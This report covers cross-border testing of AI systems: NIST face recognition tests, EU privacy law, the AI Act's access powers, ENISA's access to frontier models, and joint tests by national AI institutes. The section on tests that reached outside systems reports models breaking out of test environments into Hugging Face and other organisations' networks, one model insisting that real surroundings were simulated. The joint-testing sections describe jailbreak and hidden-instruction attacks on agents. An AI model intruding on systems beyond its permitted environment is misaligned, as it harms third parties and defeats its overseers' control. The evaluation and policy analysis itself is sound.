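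## Personal data, privacy law and the US face recognition tests

NIST has long tested face recognition in much the same way as an authorised British organisation could test an American image generator. Developers from any country send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs collected by US agencies and publishes the error rates but keeps the photographs.

Bringing the model to the data lets a developer learn how its software performs on photographs it could not easily obtain legally. It also ties the test to the country that has the photographs.

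### How NIST runs the tests

Face recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two such lists are. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the software treats the photographs as showing the same person. Verification compares two photographs, as at a passport gate. Identification searches for a face among thousands or millions. A false positive is a match between photographs of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photographs of the same person.

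NIST opens its tests to developers worldwide and charges them nothing. A test has five main steps:

1. The developer signs a participation agreement. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) rules out anonymous entries.
2. The developer sends its software encrypted and already compiled, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code. NIST agrees not to pass it to anyone else without permission.
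3. NIST checks that the software gives the same output on its computers as on the developer's.
4. NIST runs the software on the test photographs. The software may not learn from them or contact any server. If it tries to make contact, NIST stops all the developer's tests and deletes its reports.
5. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

The rules in the third and fourth steps come from *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019). The FAQ also limits developers to one submission every four months, partly to stop them from tuning their software to the test. Neither document gives privacy law as a reason for these restrictions.

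According to the FAQs, the software may have to process child exploitation images, but NIST refuses to supply samples because possessing them is illegal in most jurisdictions. A developer can still find out how well its software might help identify victims without having the images.

### The 2019 study of demographic differences

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports the best-known results. The researchers tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were police mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits and images of travellers entering the United States. According to NIST, they came from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, and none came from social media or video surveillance.

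False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In the good-quality application photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false positives than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

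Some algorithms developed in China reversed part of the pattern and had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. The photographs used in training might explain this, but the study did not investigate causes. It also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups, so large differences can be avoided.

Only the mugshots came with a record of race. For the other photographs, Grother and colleagues used country of birth as a rough substitute and restricted the analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

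### The programme in 2026

NIST has since split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers identity, and the other programme covers other face analysis, such as age estimation. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in testing in 2025, but NIST was publishing new results again by early 2026.

For verification software, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports the lowest and highest false positive rates among 50 groups, formed from five regions of birth, five age ranges and two sexes. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to produce three false positives per 100,000 comparisons overall. It uses the same threshold for every group, as most real systems do.

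An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In *Face Recognition*, a June presentation, Grother (2026) shows one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35. The rates marked for different regions range from about one false positive in 24,000 comparisons to one in 1,550, a roughly fifteenfold difference at the same threshold. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such differences remained in September's results.

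In October, NIST began requiring new participants in the search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in verification, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. The rule restricts entry by performance, not nationality.

Grother's presentation includes results for the Chinese developers CloudWalk, Megvii and SenseTime. If the United States excluded some countries' developers from the tests, the photographs would stay where they are, but NIST would have less software to compare, and foreign buyers would also lose the comparison with those developers' software.

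### Why the EU would struggle to build the same test

Suppose an EU institute wanted to repeat the 2019 study with visa photographs held by a national government. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, would not forbid this outright, but the institute would have to solve several problems first.

Face recognition tests can involve sensitive data. Under the GDPR, a photograph of a face is ordinary personal data until someone processes it with technology that can identify the person. It then becomes biometric data, and Article 9 bans its use for identification unless an exception applies. Article 9 also covers data about racial or ethnic origin, which a test of demographic differences often needs in addition to the faces.

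One exception is explicit consent, which is practical for a few hundred volunteers but hardly for millions of past visa applicants. Another exception covers scientific research and statistics, but the institute needs an EU or national law that permits the processing and protects the people in the photographs. Such laws differ between member states, so a collection that is lawful in one country might be unlawful in another.

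The GDPR normally stops an organisation from reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for, but it treats research and statistics as compatible if there are safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. It is less clear whether a permanent testing service for commercial developers counts as research. The regulation's preamble favours a broad reading that includes technological development, but an institute that relied on the preamble alone would be taking a legal risk. Using police photographs would also bring in a separate directive on law enforcement data.

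The GDPR also restricts transfers abroad. Sending the photographs to NIST, or letting an American tester view them remotely, would need a further legal basis, such as a binding agreement between public authorities. Running the software in Europe avoids this problem because only error rates need to leave, but the institute still needs permission to process the faces.

American privacy law is looser. The Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal agencies' records, generally protects only US citizens and permanent residents. Many of NIST's test photographs are of foreigners who applied for visas or immigration benefits, including people born in Poland. These applicants gave their photographs directly to American agencies, so no European authority had to approve a transfer.

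Europe has smaller tests, including one hosted by the University of Bologna for software that detects morphs, which are passport photographs that blend two people's faces. The university's researchers built the hidden test collection from photographs of 150 people. It is useful for studying morphs but far too small to measure, across dozens of demographic groups, an error that occurs once in 24,000 comparisons.

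None of this shows that a test moved to the United States because of privacy law. NIST runs its tests there because it is an American agency with access to American government photographs. The GDPR may have helped to prevent a European equivalent, but that is an inference from the text of the law, and cost or a lack of interest could also explain the absence.

### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

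EU legislators recognised that a developer can hardly check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, therefore let providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include many used in policing, border control and recruitment.

The conditions required a provider to show that synthetic, anonymised or other less sensitive data would not work. The provider also had to control and record access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

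The European Commission proposed changing this in November 2025 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law. The part on AI became *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The regulation put the exception in a new Article 4a. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the old rule covered only providers of high-risk systems, while the new one extends to bias detection in AI models and systems more generally.

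The safeguards were contested. National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators in January to allow such processing only where strictly necessary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* opens with that condition for high-risk systems, and Orrick lists timely deletion and limits on onward sharing among the mandatory safeguards. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, still argues that the amendments weaken or complicate the protection of sensitive data.

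The new article makes it easier for a company to test its own model but does not require it to. For many high-risk systems, the duty to examine training and test data for bias now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The exception also does little to help an independent institute that wants to collect one set of photographs and test everyone's software on it, because the institute neither builds nor uses those systems. The limits on sharing discourage companies from pooling their data.

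The other part of the omnibus may bring further changes by amending the GDPR itself. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported in July that this proposal was still in the legislative process.

### Reliance without a treaty

A buyer outside the United States can read NIST's results for free and rely on them to choose a supplier. No agreement obliges a foreign government to accept the results, and NIST does not seek one.

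Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and an explicit requirement in some. The article does not distinguish between American and foreign buyers, but the participation of foreign developers suggests that the results also matter outside the United States. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* lists entrants from Vietnam and India in a single round, and one of them, GTEL OTS, supplies software for Vietnamese infrastructure. These companies may want American customers, but a published ranking also helps them at home.

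NIST discourages buyers from treating a test result as certification. Developers that advertise their scores must state that the results are not an endorsement. The software they submit may be a prototype, so a police force could buy a product that differs from the version NIST tested.

In Britain, a police force is responsible for checking face recognition software for bias, even if a supplier or foreign laboratory has tested it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in the *Bridges* case that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by using live face recognition without taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. A published American result can help a force meet that duty, especially if it covers the same version of the software.

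### Whether American results apply elsewhere

NIST's photographs may not resemble the images that cameras record in other countries. A visa photograph shows a still face in good light, while a camera above a shopping street records people who are moving, looking down or half hidden. People who apply to enter the United States are also not a random sample of their home countries' populations.

The 2019 study contains good evidence for this objection. In the mugshots, false negatives were more common among Asian people and American Indians than among black or white people. In the lower-quality border images, they were generally more common among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Different photographic conditions changed which groups had the most false negatives. Grother and colleagues therefore advise owners to measure their own algorithm on their own images.

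British police had the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, test the live system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. The laboratory reported in 2023. About 400 volunteers gave their consent and walked past the cameras to reproduce the conditions on the street. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false positives between ethnic groups at a strict threshold, but black people had more false positives at looser thresholds.

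In December 2025, the Home Office published worse results from the laboratory's tests of a different system, which searches the Police National Database for faces. At one setting, searches produced false positives for 0.04% of white people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of black people. The rate for black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people, a gap as large as the widest in the American study.

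The two British tests support a limited use of NIST's results. They correctly indicated that large differences were possible, and a buyer could use them to rule out weak software. But a British force could not use them to predict how its own system would perform with its own cameras and threshold.

### Real conversations and health records

Testing language models raises the same problem. The most realistic test of a chatbot would use real conversations, in which people mention their illnesses, politics and relatives. An outside evaluator would need a legal basis to receive copies of European users' conversations, and a second one to take them abroad.

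Developers can test with artificial conversations instead of real ones. Anthropic did this when it tested its nuclear classifier with the NNSA, partly to protect users' privacy. This is a documented case of privacy affecting a test, although it changed the test's materials and not its location. The artificial conversations did not reveal the classifier's false alarms, which appeared only on real conversations.

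An evaluator could also send its test to the developer, which would run it on the stored conversations and return only the scores. This protects users better than handing over copies, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to run the test properly. NIST doesn't have to trust developers in this way because it holds the photographs and runs the software itself.

Testing an AI model on health records requires the hospital to share its records or the developer to share its model, and each has reasons not to. PhysioNet, an American repository of medical data, restricts users from sending its hospital records to online AI services because that would share them with a third party. A hospital can download an open-weight model and test it on its own computers. To test a closed model, it needs either a contract that lets the developer's servers process the records or a copy of the model's weights.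 Developers guard those weights far more closely than face recognition companies guard their compiled software.

The EU is building a version of NIST's arrangement for health data. Under the European Health Data Space, a regulation adopted in 2025, researchers and companies will be able to apply to test algorithms on health records inside secure computing environments and take out only results that don't identify anyone. Most of these rules apply from 2029. They could give European evaluators a lawful way to test a model on sensitive data that someone else holds, and for purposes other than detecting bias, which the new Article 4a does not provide.

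## The European Union's power to test models and what it accepts from abroad

The European Health Data Space will help evaluators who have a model but need records to test it on. For evaluators who lack the model, the relevant EU law is the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, it has let the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. But so far European testers have obtained the strongest American models by negotiation, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what developers do with a model before release.

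### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the main powers are to request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

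The Act places its strictest duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". These developers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, including cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the AI. They must also notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model, so the AI Office may learn about it well before release.

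In practice the AI Office starts with conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A case that went all the way would run roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office requests documents under Article 91. The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing.
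2. If the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under Article 92. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states.
3. The Commission adopts a decision demanding access. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the European Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and the time limit, and may set minimum standards for the connection's speed and capacity.
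4. The AI Office's staff, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints, test the model.
5. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it.
6. Before a fine, the developer can see the file and answer the preliminary findings. These procedural rights are among the subjects of the implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

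The rule about connection speed prevents a developer from granting access but making the model too slow for a test that needs thousands of answers.

The Act requires outside experts to have relevant expertise, be independent of developers and be able to work objectively, but it does not require them to be EU citizens. Article 92 also does not require the testing to take place in the EU, so an expert in Brussels could test a model running in Virginia. US export rules would still apply to any controlled information the expert received from the model.

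Staffing is a more immediate limit. The Next Web has reported that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports the work. The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation by early December 2026, so the speed and quality of such a test are still unknown.

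### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to models through negotiation. Anthropic announced the original Mythos in April 2026. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the EU would make sure it received access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

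Anthropic offered ENISA access to an advanced AI security model after meeting Commission officials in San Francisco on 29 May. The EU first had to arrange secure access, and an ENISA official confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have it, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 12 June, the American export order stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to any foreigner without a licence.

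Accounts differ on whether ENISA lost access it already had or only the prospect of getting it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) names the agency among European bodies that the order cut off without notice, which fits poorly with the ENISA official's statement. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes months of difficult negotiation over the nature and scope of access, with the export order as a further obstacle. The order therefore probably delayed a test that had not begun. It is hard to say how much of the delay it caused, because the two sides were still negotiating.

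The Commission raised the problem with the White House. It had little leverage over Anthropic because its enforcement powers were still weeks from taking effect. Britain had already asked for an exemption and been told there was "zero chance" of one.

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to an AFP story in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had been quicker to grant access. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports. The agency had earlier received another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Newman's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (2026).

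ENISA's work on Mythos 5 came too late to count as pre-deployment testing, because selected partners had already been using the model for three months. Going by The Next Web's timeline, Astra was probably also public by the time ENISA received it, whereas AISI had tested it before release. A late test can still help European governments and companies prepare their defences.

The terms of ENISA's access to Mythos 5 are mostly secret. Techzine reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defensive purposes. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA is testing.

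The location of the tests is also uncertain, because officials have not said where the model runs. ENISA has its headquarters in Greece, but its staff could be accessing the model on servers in the United States. If so, another order like the one in June could end the tests at once.

Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not to a formal decision. The Next Web presents the access as an early example of the AI Act at work and credits Article 55, but that article sets out developers' duties. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to demand access to a model. The Commission's new powers may have strengthened its position in the talks, but it has not said so, and OpenAI had offered the EU a model before those powers existed.

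Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive, would be a harder case for the Commission. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market, and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for American organisations. The Commission has much weaker grounds for demanding a model that its developer keeps out of Europe, even though criminals or spies who obtained the model could use it against European networks.

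### Plans for a European testing capacity

The European Commission responded to this dependence in July. Its *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises an EU evaluation capacity that will support the AI Office and is due to operate in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will also build a secure platform where operators in sectors such as energy and finance can test AI in simulated environments.

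The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* gives the end of 2026 as the target for both the platform and a "blueprint" for how developers should grant access to their models. The blueprint is to include contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states.

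The Record notes that the plan has no legal force. According to the plan itself, access to the best models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions". A platform would give testers computers and secure premises, but someone would still have to supply the model. Joint purchasing might get Europe better terms, but a contract with an American developer would not override an American export order.

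### Independent evaluators under the Code of Practice

European law already gives developers a reason to use outside testers, including foreign ones. In July 2025 the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed it. Those that haven't signed must show in another way that they meet the same legal duties.

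The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to doing their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer may skip the external test if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

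Evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect trade secrets. The developer has to give them enough access, information and time. It should not store or study their test inputs or the model's answers without permission, since a developer that knew the questions could train the model to pass. Any evaluators' reports go to the AI Office with the developer's account of the model's risks, as far as confidentiality allows.

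The Code does not require an evaluator to be European. A qualified American company could run the external test in California, and the developer could count it towards its commitments in the EU. Whether the test counts depends on the evaluator's competence and independence, and no government has to approve the test first.

The developer, however, chooses the evaluator and judges whether it is qualified, though the AI Office may ask questions later. The Commission plans to have criteria for third-party evaluators by 2027. Until then, two developers could interpret "adequately qualified" quite differently.

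### What a foreign government's test counts for

A report by AISI or CAISI has no legal effect of its own in the EU. The Act does not oblige the Commission to accept the report's conclusions, and a good result abroad does not exempt a developer from a European evaluation.

The AI Office can still rely on such a report without formally recognising it. If CAISI tests a model's cyber abilities and the developer sends the AI Office sufficiently detailed findings, the AI Office may decide that it can judge compliance without its own test, since Article 92 allows a compliance evaluation only when the documents are insufficient. An alarming report could instead give the AI Office a reason to investigate.

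Secrecy limits even that. CAISI runs some tests in classified environments, and a developer may have no right to forward the results. In the other direction, Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulatory authorities only if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. AISI is not a regulator, so it might not qualify even if Britain and the EU made one.

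Article 39 of the Act comes closer to mutual recognition, but only for high-risk systems. If the EU has an agreement with another country, an assessment body set up under that country's law can be authorised to do the work of a European one, provided it meets the same or equivalent requirements. Its certificates would then have legal force in the EU.

General-purpose models need no certificate before sale, so Article 39 gives AISI and CAISI no role in approving them. Article 39 will also have limited effect on high-risk systems, because developers do their own assessments for most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and the main rules for those systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

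California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows a limited form of substitution. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard is treated as complying with California's, and breaks state law if it then violates that standard. The provision covers only incident reporting, not safety tests, so a CAISI evaluation does not replace anything SB 53 requires. Still, SB 53 specifies when another government's rules can replace its own, which the AI Act does not do for tests of general-purpose models.

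### Tests that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, developers' own tests caused the kind of harm they were supposed to help prevent. OpenAI disclosed in July that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its cyber evaluations and on 30 July announced three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

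OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic's models already had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the private evaluator that ran the tests with it. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In both companies' tests, the models ran without the usual safeguards so that researchers could measure their full abilities.

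Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and extended its search to about 481 million records without finding another of similar severity. In July it had attributed the incidents mainly to human operational failures, but by September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way. Mythos 5 in particular kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real.

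Anthropic has commissioned METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, to conduct an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may give it confidential information. The company has also set requirements for outside partners to meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

AISI, a government tester, also reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, and it paused its riskiest tests after an incident in August. AISI's testers have less access to a developer's monitoring tools than the developer's staff do, so requiring outside evaluators can add risk unless their test environments are as secure as the developer's.

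Two of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered did not notice until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic has not named the victims, so outsiders cannot tell which countries' laws applied to the damage.

### Whether the research exemptions cover these tests

The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, but does not exclude "testing in real world conditions".

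On the narrow reading of the Commission's powers, Article 2(8) excludes the incidents because they happened during tests before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took this position in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). He said legislators had not foreseen agents escaping from tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one a company had put into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) gives a fuller account of the Euronews report, including the Commission's reply.

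The Commission accepts that it cannot police ordinary tests. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the Hugging Face incident as an example, and Euronews notes that it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. Mentioning development would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The exception for tests in real-world conditions also seems to help the Commission, since the models did act on real systems.

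The Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions weakens that second argument. It describes a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The developers had planned a simulation, and the system was not intended to break into a third party's network. Scannell's reading therefore fits Article 2(8) better, while the Commission's fits Article 55 and the law's general aim.

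The research exemption in Article 2(6) is less likely to decide the dispute, because it requires research to be a model's sole purpose, and OpenAI and Anthropic develop most of their models for sale. It could matter for the internal research model in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the company did not intend that model for general release. But Anthropic would probably lose the exemption if it also used the model for ordinary commercial work.

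The Commission could avoid part of the problem by investigating the developers' risk assessments instead of the tests. Once a model is on the EU market, its developer must be able to show that it assessed the risks properly. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. Anthropic has conceded that its pre-release checks did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. But the Act doesn't require perfect foresight, so the Commission would still have to show that the checks fell short of what counted as competent evaluation at the time.

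If the Commission's broader reading prevails, a developer in California could have to answer to the Commission for a test it ran entirely on American computers, provided the model escaped and caused damage in Europe. The developer could not know beforehand whether the Act would apply, but it could make an escape much less likely by properly isolating the test from the internet, which is presumably what the Commission wants. On the narrow reading, the victims would have to rely on other laws, such as those on hacking and negligence.

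### The information requests and possible investigations

The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced this in Dublin in October and said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. All three concern how developers manage the risks of models on the market, so the requests do not depend entirely on the disputed reading of Article 2(8).

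The Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any EU-based organisations. The answer could be decisive for Anthropic, because the public record does not connect any of its incidents to Europe.

American law may reach the same conduct more easily, because regulators and courts there don't have to decide when a model enters the European market. Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, reports that the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies on 14 October. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

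Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were still assessing the companies' replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation or found that either company had broken the Act.

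## Joint testing by national AI institutes

The AI Office has more experience testing models alongside other governments than using its legal powers. It belongs to a network of ten government bodies that has published three joint testing exercises since 2024. These exercises are good evidence on whether one country could rely on another's results, because they show what happens when several competent teams test the same model.

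The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a statement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

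### A school maths test in three countries

Before that first meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used public question sets that strong models had already mastered, because they wanted to study the process of joint testing more than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published scores for two of the sets, GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K contains school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension, includes questions that cannot be answered from the passage, and gives partial credit.

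| Institute | GSM8K at first | GSM8K after joint debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| Britain | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write. Either setting can lower the score, because the software may miss a correct answer or cut the model off before it reaches one.

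After the repair, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the mistakes Singapore first counted came from faults in the test.

The SQuAD2.0 scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering, while the other two gave it basic instructions. Nobody had made an error, so debugging could not remove the difference. The American score better reflects what the model can do with careful prompting, and the other two are closer to what a casual user would get.

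### Ten languages and five kinds of harm

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covers two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The teams tested whether the models' safeguards worked in ten languages against requests involving privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, and against attempts to trick the models into ignoring their rules.

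The members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Speakers of each language then judged the answers, and on average found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English.

A third AI model also graded the answers, and the human graders often disagreed with it. The disagreement rate reached 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Answers often began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The AI grader accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it for explaining too much.

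National law also affected how the institutes graded answers. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Under those standards, some prompts written to test malicious use no longer tested it. Two institutes could therefore disagree about whether the same answer was harmful and each be right under its own law.

### Agents with simulated tools

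The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participating members. The United States is not among them and was also absent from the second exercise, although the testers used American software for one set of tasks.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its team gave two models simulated tools, such as email, and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but required the model to read a file containing a hidden malicious instruction. One model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% across languages. The other averaged about 23%, with rates from 14% to 35%. Each language's figure comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a two-point difference between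 languages represents only about three tasks.

Some of the safe behaviour resulted from a lack of capability. On leaks of sensitive information, one model's safety score was eight points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found that the model was worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones, and expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

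Britain led the cybersecurity work. AISI, Australia and the AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time to see which affected the score. The choice of puzzles mattered most. In one comparison, the stronger model solved 67.5% of Intercode, an easier set, and 10.5% of Cybench, a harder one.

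### How two competent institutes get different scores

Suppose AISI and CAISI both want to measure how well a model can hack. Their scores could diverge at every stage of the test:

1. **Model version.** Each institute obtains the model, but one name can cover several versions. AISI reports that a later version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the early version, and also completed a second simulated network that no model had completed before. The company that hosts a model can also change its performance, for instance by compressing it to save money, as the network's own guidance warns (NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026)).
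2. **Safeguards.** If only one institute has a copy with the safeguards switched off, the other may record a refusal as a lack of ability.
3. **Prompts.** Each institute writes instructions for the model. The SQuAD2.0 scores show how much this can matter, although changing the agents' instructions in the third exercise had no statistically clear effect.
4. **Tools.** When the testers removed a tool for running programs in Python, the agents usually found a way around the problem. On Intercode, however, one model then used 13 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and the other used 120 times as many. An institute with a tight budget might have stopped them before they finished.
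5. **Token budget and randomness.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, so a higher limit helps only a model that would have used it well. A setting called temperature controls how random the model's choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's Intercode score by about 39% and hardly affected the other.
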